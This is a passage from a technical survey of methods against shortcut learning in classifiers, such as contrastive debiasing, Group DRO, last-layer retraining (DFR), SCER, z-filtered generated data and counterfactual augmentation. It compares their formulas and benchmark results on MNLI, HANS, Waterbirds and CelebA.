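$$L_{\text{DCT}} = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot h_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(h_i \cdot h_k/\tau)}$$

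where τ is a temperature of 0.04, and the full loss is 0.9 times cross-entropy plus 0.1 times this term. The positives come from training examples that TinyBERT gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6, and the method takes the 150 that are least similar to the anchor. The key negative is the example with a different label that lies closest to the anchor in TinyBERT's own representation. It changes from epoch to epoch, because Lyu and colleagues use the version of TinyBERT from the matching point in its training. For an entailed pair with high overlap, a typical positive would be an entailed pair with little overlap, and the negative a non-entailed pair with high overlap.

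They also used *probes* to measure how much of the shortcut remained. Probes are small classifiers that predict from the representation whether an example contains a given shortcut. Lower probe accuracy means the shortcut is harder to detect.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | Overlap probe | Subsequence probe | Negation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 61.2 | 88.8 | 90.9 | 85.4 |
| Reweighting | 82.6 | 66.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
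| PoE | 81.6 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 86.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.2 | 64.9 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 89.2 |
| DCT | 84.2 | 68.3 | 85.4 | 89.0 | 80.3 |

All three output-based methods made the shortcuts easier to decode from the model's internal representations than in standard BERT, while DCT made them harder to decode. DCT also had the best HANS score and did not lose accuracy on MNLI. It raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 63.3% without lowering accuracy on FEVER.

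The reduction is still modest, since a probe detects overlap correctly 85% of the time. Lyu and colleagues' second measure, *compression*, compares how many bits it takes to transmit the probe's labels with and without the representation. A score of 1 means the representation saves no bits. For overlap, the score was 3.29 for BERT, 4.34 for confidence regularization and 2.79 for DCT. DCT's score is the lowest but well above 1, so its representation still encodes the shortcut.

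Both sampling rules improved the HANS score. It fell to 65.9% with random positives, 65.8% with random negatives, and 63.2% with plain contrastive learning, which uses neither rule. Using random positives also removes some reweighting, because DCT adds the examples that TinyBERT misclassifies to the training set a second time. The confidence threshold matters about as much as the sampling rules. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered the score to 64.9%, and it would be hard to choose between the two values without looking at HANS.

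For images, Barbano and colleagues describe bias as an ordering of distances. A digit 3 on a red background lies closer to other red 3s than to blue 3s, even when both are closer than any other digit. Their penalty, FairKL, makes the two sets of distances alike. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the distances from the anchor to images with the same label and the same shortcut value, and μ′ and σ′² the same quantities for images with the same label and a different shortcut value. Treating both sets as normally distributed, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

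$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu')^2}{\sigma'^2} - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2} - 1\right]$$

It is zero only when both the means and the variances match. An earlier method, EnD, matched only the means, so the same-colour images could still be spread differently around the anchor, which left some of the ordering intact. Barbano and colleagues apply the same idea to images with different labels.

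On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999, adding FairKL raised accuracy from 11.8% to 79.9% with cross-entropy and from 33.2% to 90.5% with a contrastive loss. ReBias reached 22.7%, but the comparison is unequal because FairKL was given the background colour of every training image. On nine-class ImageNet, FairKL had no such labels and used scores from a texture network instead. The gains there were much smaller, from 92.7% to 94.8% on the texture-balanced measure and from 30.5% to 35.7% on ImageNet-A, and part of them may come from the contrastive loss.

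### Comparing which words the models use

A different kind of similarity can correct PoE. Amirkhani and Pilehvar had found that BERT often relies on different words from the bias model on examples that both get right, so that down-weighting those examples wastes data. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turn this finding into a training method. For each token, they multiply its input vector by the gradient of the predicted label's score and take the length of the result, which estimates how much the token matters. The cosine similarity ρ between the two models' lists of token scores then decides how much PoE to apply:

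$$L = \rho^*\, L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,(1 - \rho^*)\, L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \rho^* = \rho^{\,\hat p(y)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\hat p(y)$ is the combined PoE prediction for the correct label, and α and β are hyperparameters. An example gets PoE's small gradient if the two models use the same words, and ordinary training if they use different words.

Suppose the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the main model gives each of three labels a probability of one third, and α and β are both 1. PoE's gradient on the correct logit is then −0.10, while standard training's is about −0.67. If ρ* is treated as a fixed weight, the new loss gives about −0.15 at a similarity of 0.9 and about −0.53 at a similarity of 0.2. The exponent limits this shift toward standard training to examples where the combined prediction is correct. When $\hat p(y)$ is near zero, ρ* is near 1 and the loss is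 close to PoE, regardless of which words the models use.

Over six seeds, the method scored 82.8% on MNLI and 68.1% on HANS. PoE with the same kind of bias model scored 81.1% and 68.0%, and PoE mixed with a fixed share of cross-entropy scored 83.3% and 66.6%. On FEVER-Symmetric, the method scored 67.0%, against 65.2% for the same mixture without the word comparison. The standard deviations on that test set are about two points, so the benefit of comparing words over only mixing in cross-entropy is plausible but small.

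Modarressi and colleagues compared their method only with methods they had rerun themselves, because published code often gave different numbers from the papers. Their reruns of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' PoE and debiased focal loss scored 63.6% and 66.1% on HANS, about three points below the reported figures. This gap is larger than many of the differences between methods in this literature.

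## Training for the worst group and retraining the last layer

Bias models and guidance networks estimate which examples lack the shortcut. If the training data have group labels, such as the background of each bird photograph, this estimate is unnecessary, and training can directly target the group where the classifier does worst.

Average loss weights each group by its size, so it is the right target only if future data have the same mix of groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore look for a classifier that does well under any mix of the groups. The loss on a mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Preparing for the least favourable mix therefore means minimising the worst group's loss.

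### Group DRO

Their method is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training examples in group $g$. The objective has two equivalent forms:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The second form suggests an algorithm that alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the network:

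$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \exp(\eta L_{g'})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

Here η and α are step sizes. In practice, each step estimates the group losses from a small batch.

Suppose a classifier relies mostly on the background and has the losses shown below. All four weights start at 0.25, and η is 0.1, as in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021). The first update multiplies the weights by 1.01, 1.22, 1.35 and 1.02, in the order of the table, and then rescales them to sum to one.

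| Group | Images | Weight in average loss | Loss | $q_g$ after one update | $q_g$ after ten, with the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.73 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The average loss is only 0.23, although the worst group's loss is 3.0. With equal group weights, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. After one update it counts as much as 83, and after ten, more than 1,100. In real training the losses would change between updates. Once the network improves on waterbirds on land, their weight grows more slowly, and another group's weight may overtake theirs.

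An earlier algorithm put all the weight on whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They prove that when the loss is convex, the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the evidence there is experimental. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

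### Why large networks need strong regularization

Large networks can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which they may memorise. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the average loss and the worst-group loss are both near their minimum, and training on one rather than the other makes little difference. The network still fails on new waterbirds on land, but the training losses no longer show it.

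Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly in two ways. One was to strengthen the L2 penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the squared size of the network's weights, by raising its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, the blond-hair task. The other was to stop training early, after one pass through the data for images and three for MNLI. They divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

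| Regularization | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO | MNLI, standard | MNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When a network can't fit all its training data, standard training gives up accuracy on the smallest groups. With a strong L2 penalty, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 35.7% on the Waterbirds training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so Group DRO's training result mostly carries over to the test set. For BERT on MNLI, a larger L2 penalty didn't help and only early stopping worked.

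Sagawa and colleagues conclude that without strong regularization, Group DRO is no better than standard training. Their results support this for CelebA and MNLI, but on Waterbirds, Group DRO with the usual settings beat standard training by 17 points.

Even with the penalty, small groups overfit more. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for overfitting that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

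$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

With $C = 2$, the best value on the validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. This allowance doesn't depend on θ, so it affects training only by changing which group counts as the worst. The allowance raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three points.

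### How far resampling and reweighting get

A simpler method is to give every group the same fixed total weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with Group DRO, using tuned settings for both. Equal weights reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, while Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. On MNLI, equal weights scored 64.8%, below the 66.4% of standard training, while Group DRO scored 77.7%.

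Fixed weights can fall short because groups differ in difficulty as well as size. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving Group DRO first. If the loss is non-convex, such weights may not exist. In a two-point example from Sagawa and colleagues, the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

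Idrissi and colleagues tested the simple methods under more favourable conditions. *Group subsampling* discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. *Group reweighting* keeps all the data but draws batches in which each group is equally common on average. For each method, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

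| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On the datasets other than MNLI, the three methods that use group labels in training are statistically indistinguishable. On Waterbirds, 224 photographs are enough to match Group DRO, though all the image networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether the benchmarks are too easy.

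Standard training, in the table's first row, scored 85.5% on Waterbirds but 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, a difference far larger than any gap between methods in the table. The wider search for settings probably explains much of this difference. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, fell by 10 points for subsampling, 15 for Group DRO, 16 for standard training and 17 for reweighting. Much of the benefit of group labels therefore comes from using them to choose a model.

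Subsampling also depends less on regularization. In a linear problem where the classes are separable, logistic regression without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin. The examples closest to the boundary determine its position, so reweighting them doesn't move it, but deleting some of them can. Something similar seems to happen in large networks. With only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10 for Group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error of a widest-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common.

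On MNLI, Group DRO leads by more than eight points. Only about 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut doesn't help on most examples and the classifier has to learn other features. Subsampling removes this mild shortcut but discards more than 95% of the training data. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that Group DRO can correct it more gently.

### The case for retraining only the last layer

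Group DRO changes how the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is unnecessary, because standard training already learns the features the task needs but the last layer weights them incorrectly.

To test this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

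| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the matching background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most such birds in the worst group. But it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on grey-background images. Its scores before the softmax were also close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, as one would expect if the network represented the two separately and the last layer added them.

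Pretraining on ImageNet could explain why these networks represent birds so well, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as an easy cue. The bottom half determined the label and showed one of two classes that were harder to tell apart, such as coats and dresses or cars and trucks. When the top half always matched the label in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier could still recover the coats and dresses from its internal representation with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the classifier could recover all of them nearly as well as a network trained without the cue. The diagnosis therefore holds for a wide range of shortcut strengths, but it fails if the shortcut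 is perfect and much easier to learn than the task.

### DFR step by step

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this test into a method:

1. Train a network on the full training set in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Build a small group-balanced dataset, usually from the validation data, by keeping all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each of the others.
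4. Fit a new last layer on the frozen features by logistic regression. An L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, lets it drop features it doesn't need.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different random samples and average the resulting weights.

Only the strength of the L1 penalty needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it using half the validation data, then refit the last layer on all the validation data. Computing the features takes one pass through the data, and fitting the new layer takes minutes even for ImageNet.

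DFR is close to group subsampling, but it applies the subsampling only to the last layer, so the rest of the network can still learn from all the data. The worst-group results were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR was slightly ahead on Waterbirds, slightly behind on CelebA and three points behind on MNLI. On both image datasets, its average accuracy was about four points below that of standard training.

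The Waterbirds comparison isn't quite even, because DFR trains its last layer on the validation set, while Group DRO uses that set only to choose settings. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in the validation set equally between backgrounds, so it contains well over a hundred waterbirds on land. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes a version of DFR that refits the last layer on training data. This version scored 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with the 92.9% and 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with validation data. The network has already fitted the training images, so they are probably a poor guide to which features work on new ones.

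### Which baseline figures are right?

Newer papers often copy these results, but not always from the same source. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 92.9% for DFR, the figure Kirichenko and colleagues reported, and 89.9% for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues' paper gives 91.4% for Group DRO and doesn't include 89.9% for Waterbirds, so the lower figure probably comes from a later rerun. Using it doubles DFR's lead from 1.5 points to 3. For CelebA, *SAGE* gives the original figures for both methods.

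Results in other papers vary more. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for DFR on Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports only 82.2% for Group DRO and 90.7% for DFR. DFR's results vary much less, possibly because it has only one setting to tune. If a new method beats Group DRO by five points on Waterbirds, the reason may only be a weak baseline.

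### Is the last layer really the problem?

Retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out data aren't group-balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought large gains when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. They had first suspected that retraining on fresh data itself corrected a bias caused by *neural collapse*, in which a network's representations of each class shrink towards a single point during training. Large groups dominate that point, so a last layer trained on it could be biased. But the collapse didn't occur within the usual training time.

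They explain a variant called automatic feature reweighting in the same way. It weights each held-out example in proportion to $\beta_y \exp(-\gamma \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the original network's probability for the correct class and $\beta_y$ compensates for differences in class size. With γ = 4, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.9$. Most examples with a low $\hat p$ come from small groups, so the weighting roughly balances the groups without group labels.

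Other results suggest that the earlier layers matter too. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures, the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture rose from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard useful features before the last layer. They retrain a classifier on selected features from every layer and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

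*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than DFR, probably because it can update every layer and learn from the whole training set. DFR usually converged within a few epochs, while Group DRO often needed several hundred.

Neither method does well without bias-conflicting examples. When *Automated Background Swapping* removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training data, DFR scored 15.1% on the worst group and Group DRO 27.6%. If the data for refitting the last layer also lack those groups, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does, so the data provide no basis for relying on the bird instead, however well the network represents both.

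### SCER: penalising the shortcut direction

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, which combines Group DRO with a constraint on the representation. SCER computes the mean representation $\mu_{y,a}$ of each group with label $y$ and shortcut value $a$. The *spurious direction* $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the average difference between the means of groups with the same label and different shortcut values, such as waterbirds on land and on water. The *core direction* $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is the average difference between the means of groups with different labels and the same shortcut value, such as waterbirds and landbirds on land.

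The classifier's reliance on a direction Δ depends on how closely the last layer's weights align with it. If $\beta_j$ is the weight vector for class $j$, $m$ the number of classes and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations, then

$$R(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\beta_j \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top \Sigma\, \beta_j}}, \qquad L = L_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}} R(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) - \lambda_{\text{core}} R(\Delta_{\text{core}})$$

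where $L_{\text{DRO}}$ is the Group DRO loss. Training lowers reliance on the spurious direction and raises it on the core direction.

The argument for this loss is a theorem about a simplified case with two classes, normally distributed groups that share a covariance matrix, and a shortcut that is almost always right in training. Let $s$ and $c$ be a linear classifier's reliance on the spurious and core directions. Park and colleagues prove that the classifier's error is normally $\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2}(s - c))$ on the minority groups and $\Phi(-\tfrac{1}{2}(s + c))$ on the majority groups, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s = 2$ and $c = 3$, the errors are 31% and 0.6%. Reducing $s$ to 1 lowers the minority error to 16% and raises the majority error to 2.3%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the practical loss works, because the loss takes the absolute value of each coordinate's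 difference, while the theorem keeps the sign.

SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 76.8% on MNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. Park and colleagues compare the Waterbirds result with 78.6% for Group DRO, a figure from an earlier benchmark study. SCER is slightly behind Sagawa and colleagues' original Group DRO results on Waterbirds and MNLI, and 2.5 points ahead on CelebA.

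Their experiments with coloured digits better isolate the effect of the added terms, because setting both λs to zero gives plain Group DRO. When the colour matched the label 95% of the time, the terms raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. At 99%, SCER scored 56.0% and Group DRO 38.7%. With one group missing from training, SCER scored 59.6% and Group DRO 44.1%. The constraint seems to help most when bias-conflicting examples are very rare.

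### What labels each method needs

| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All examples | To choose settings |
| Group subsampling and reweighting | All examples | To choose settings |
| SCER | All examples, or inferred groups | To choose settings |
| DFR | None | To fit the last layer and choose settings |

Methods such as Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure use a first network's mistakes in place of training labels, but they still need validation labels to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts DFR in the same category as Just Train Twice, which obscures the fact that DFR also trains on the validation labels. Kirichenko and colleagues defend training on these labels by arguing that nearly every method needs some labelled data for tuning, and that anyone who has such data should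 also use it to improve the model.

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with labels for lipstick instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training.

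## Repairing the training data instead of the training method

The case for repairing the data is that standard training fits whatever predicts the label. If high word overlap stopped predicting entailment in MNLI, counting shared words would no longer lower a classifier's loss, and nobody would need a bias model, a guidance model or a special objective. A repaired dataset also works with any network, including future ones.

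### Measuring how far a dataset is from balance

Repairing a dataset requires deciding which correlations count as shortcuts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The word "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They call a task a *competency problem* if every label is equally likely given any single feature, so that only combinations of features help predict the label.

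People who write training examples tend to pair certain words with certain labels. Gardner and colleagues model this with a biased writer who draws examples from a balanced two-label distribution. Whenever a certain word comes with the "wrong" label, the writer rejects the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the accepted examples that contain the word, the favoured label then has probability $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.1$ this is 0.526, compared with 0.5 for an unbiased writer. Collecting more data from the same writers makes the deviation easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

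Their test for such deviations is a z-statistic. For a feature that occurs in $n$ examples, a share $\hat p$ of which have a given label,

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected by chance, one third in NLI. Suppose "garden" occurs in 900 hypotheses and 360 of them are contradictions. Then $\hat p = 0.40$, the denominator is 0.0157, and z is 4.2. If the word occurred in only 90 hypotheses with the same share, z would be 1.3, which chance could easily produce. A very common word would reach 4.2 with a share of just 34% in 90,000 hypotheses.

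Many words in SNLI exceed the threshold, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to", which correlate weakly with the neutral label. These weak correlations seem to affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. Its average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

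### Generating new examples and filtering them

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, use this statistic to build new versions of SNLI and MNLI. They measure it for single words and word pairs, hypothesis length, the ratio of the two sentences' lengths, word overlap, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. The procedure has five steps:

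1. Fine-tune GPT-2, a language model that generates text, to write a premise, then a label, then a matching hypothesis. An extra loss term lowers the probability of each hypothesis under the wrong labels, because the plain generator often wrote pairs that didn't fit their label.
2. Run *z-filtering* on the original data. The filter goes through the examples in batches, and before each batch it finds the 20 features with the highest z for each label among the examples accepted so far. It then rejects any example that combines a label with one of that label's 20 features.
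3. Train the generator further on the accepted examples, while lowering the probability of the words that caused rejections. Without this step, z-filtering would discard about 85% of the text generated from SNLI.
4. Generate four or five million examples and keep those whose label gets a probability above 0.95 from a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original data.
5. Run z-filtering on what remains and combine it with the original data.

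If "garden" ranked among the top 20 words, the filter would reject further contradictions containing it but still accept examples with other labels. After 180 of those, 360 of the 1,080 examples containing "garden" would be contradictions, exactly one third.

Wu and colleagues combined the original and generated data in three ways. In the first, they added filtered generated examples to the unfiltered original data. In the second, they filtered both sets separately and then merged them. In the third, they filtered the original data first, then accepted only generated examples without the biased features that remained in it. All three versions of MNLI have about 740,000 examples, nearly twice the original number.

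| Model | Training data | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 83.9 | 54.4 |
| BERT | Original plus filtered generated | 84.7 | 62.6 |
| BERT | Both filtered separately | 82.5 | 65.1 |
| BERT | Both filtered in sequence | 82.6 | 67.7 |
| BERT with PoE | Original | – | 63.4 |
| BERT with PoE | Original plus filtered generated | – | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original | – | 75.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original plus filtered generated | – | 78.7 |

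BERT's gain of 13.3 points looks larger than it should because the baseline is unusually low. Standard BERT scored between 61% and 66% on HANS in most other experiments, and the 67.7% it reached here is about what PoE or confidence regularization achieves. PoE and the new data seem to complement each other, since the combination beat either one with the same data. But the PoE figures come from single runs, and Wu and colleagues chose PoE's settings separately for each challenge set. RoBERTa-large gained 2.9 points, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.3 over five runs. A two-sided t-test gives p ≈ 0.11, so the gain could be due to chance. There are no separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed halves, so a shift towards answering "non-entailment" could explain part of any of these gains.

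On SNLI-hard, the equivalent of MNLI-hard, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% with sequential filtering, and ordinary SNLI accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. Experiments with parts of the procedure removed show where the gain came from:

| Training data | Examples | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,000 | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Original, z-filtered | 127,000 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Original plus text from the plain generator | 3,717,000 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
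| Original plus text from the debiased generator | 2,577,000 | 90.9 | 82.0 |
| Sequential filtering, cut to the original size | 549,000 | 87.6 | 82.4 |

Filtering alone discarded more than three quarters of SNLI and brought almost no gain on the hard set. The generated text makes up for the lost examples. Step 4 lets a large model influence BERT through the data it selects, but this doesn't explain the result by itself, because text from the plain generator went through the same step and added only half a point. Step 4 also has a drawback that is hard to measure, because RoBERTa-large was trained on the biased data and may be least confident on the bias-conflicting examples needed in the new dataset.

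The new SNLI isn't balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. The z-statistic for the hypothesis-only model's prediction fell from above 420 for every label to about 17 or less, but the threshold for chance in a vocabulary of SNLI's size is about 5.

### Counterfactual pairs

Another way to repair a dataset is to ask people to edit each example as little as possible so that its label changes. In one example, the premise is that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" makes it a contradiction. Across the two versions, every other word appears once with each label, so only the edited word can explain the difference.

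Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show why this should work and how it can fail. In their linear model, an input has robust features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features, whose relation to the label varies. If every edit moves all the robust features to the average of the opposite class, the spurious features lose their correlation with the label in the combined data, and the best linear classifier gives them zero weight. But if the editors change only some of the robust features, the rest lose their correlation too. The classifier then gives them zero weight as well, and can perform worse than one trained without the edits. In the pizza example, it learns to use the verb but not the number of children, so it misses the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

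They tested this on crowdsourced edits of SNLI, sorted by type. Each RoBERTa model was trained on 1,400 examples, either all ordinary ones or 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The columns show accuracy on test pairs made with each type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantifier | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
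| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on phrase replacements did the least harm, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with the others. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edits while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose, as their explanation predicts.

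Collecting more edits doesn't seem to add new types fast enough. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better accuracy on MNLI than the same amount of counterfactual data. With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, compared with 59.7% for ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8%. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) conclude that if an edit takes about as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, though they still see value in such pairs for testing.

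The edits can even strengthen the shortcuts. Workers often produced a contradiction by inserting a negation, so a hypothesis with a negation was more likely to be a contradiction after the edits than before. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis has a negation but is not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. In the edited data, pairs with high word overlap also became more likely to be entailed.

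Gardner and colleagues offer a rule for avoiding this. Edited examples have no correlations between single words and labels if each edit flips the label half the time, provided that edits to different words are independent of each other and of the label changes. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, edits flipped the label a little under half the time for the typical word, and almost all correlations in the edited questions fell to chance level. In film reviews where every edit flipped the label, the edited texts had about as many correlations as the originals. Gardner and colleagues don't expect human editors to meet the independence assumptions, so they treat the rule as a guideline. The rule also applies only to the edited examples, whereas a counterfactual dataset includes the originals, which cancel the correlations of words that nobody edited.

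*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a method that uses a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment, making looser edits than crowd workers do. Classifiers trained on these rewrites beat those trained on crowdsourced edits on most test sets from other sources, although the crowdsourced edits worked better when the test examples were also human edits. This fits Joshi and He's diagnosis, but sentiment is an easier case than NLI, where a loose rewrite can easily break the relation between two sentences.

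### Generating images for rare groups

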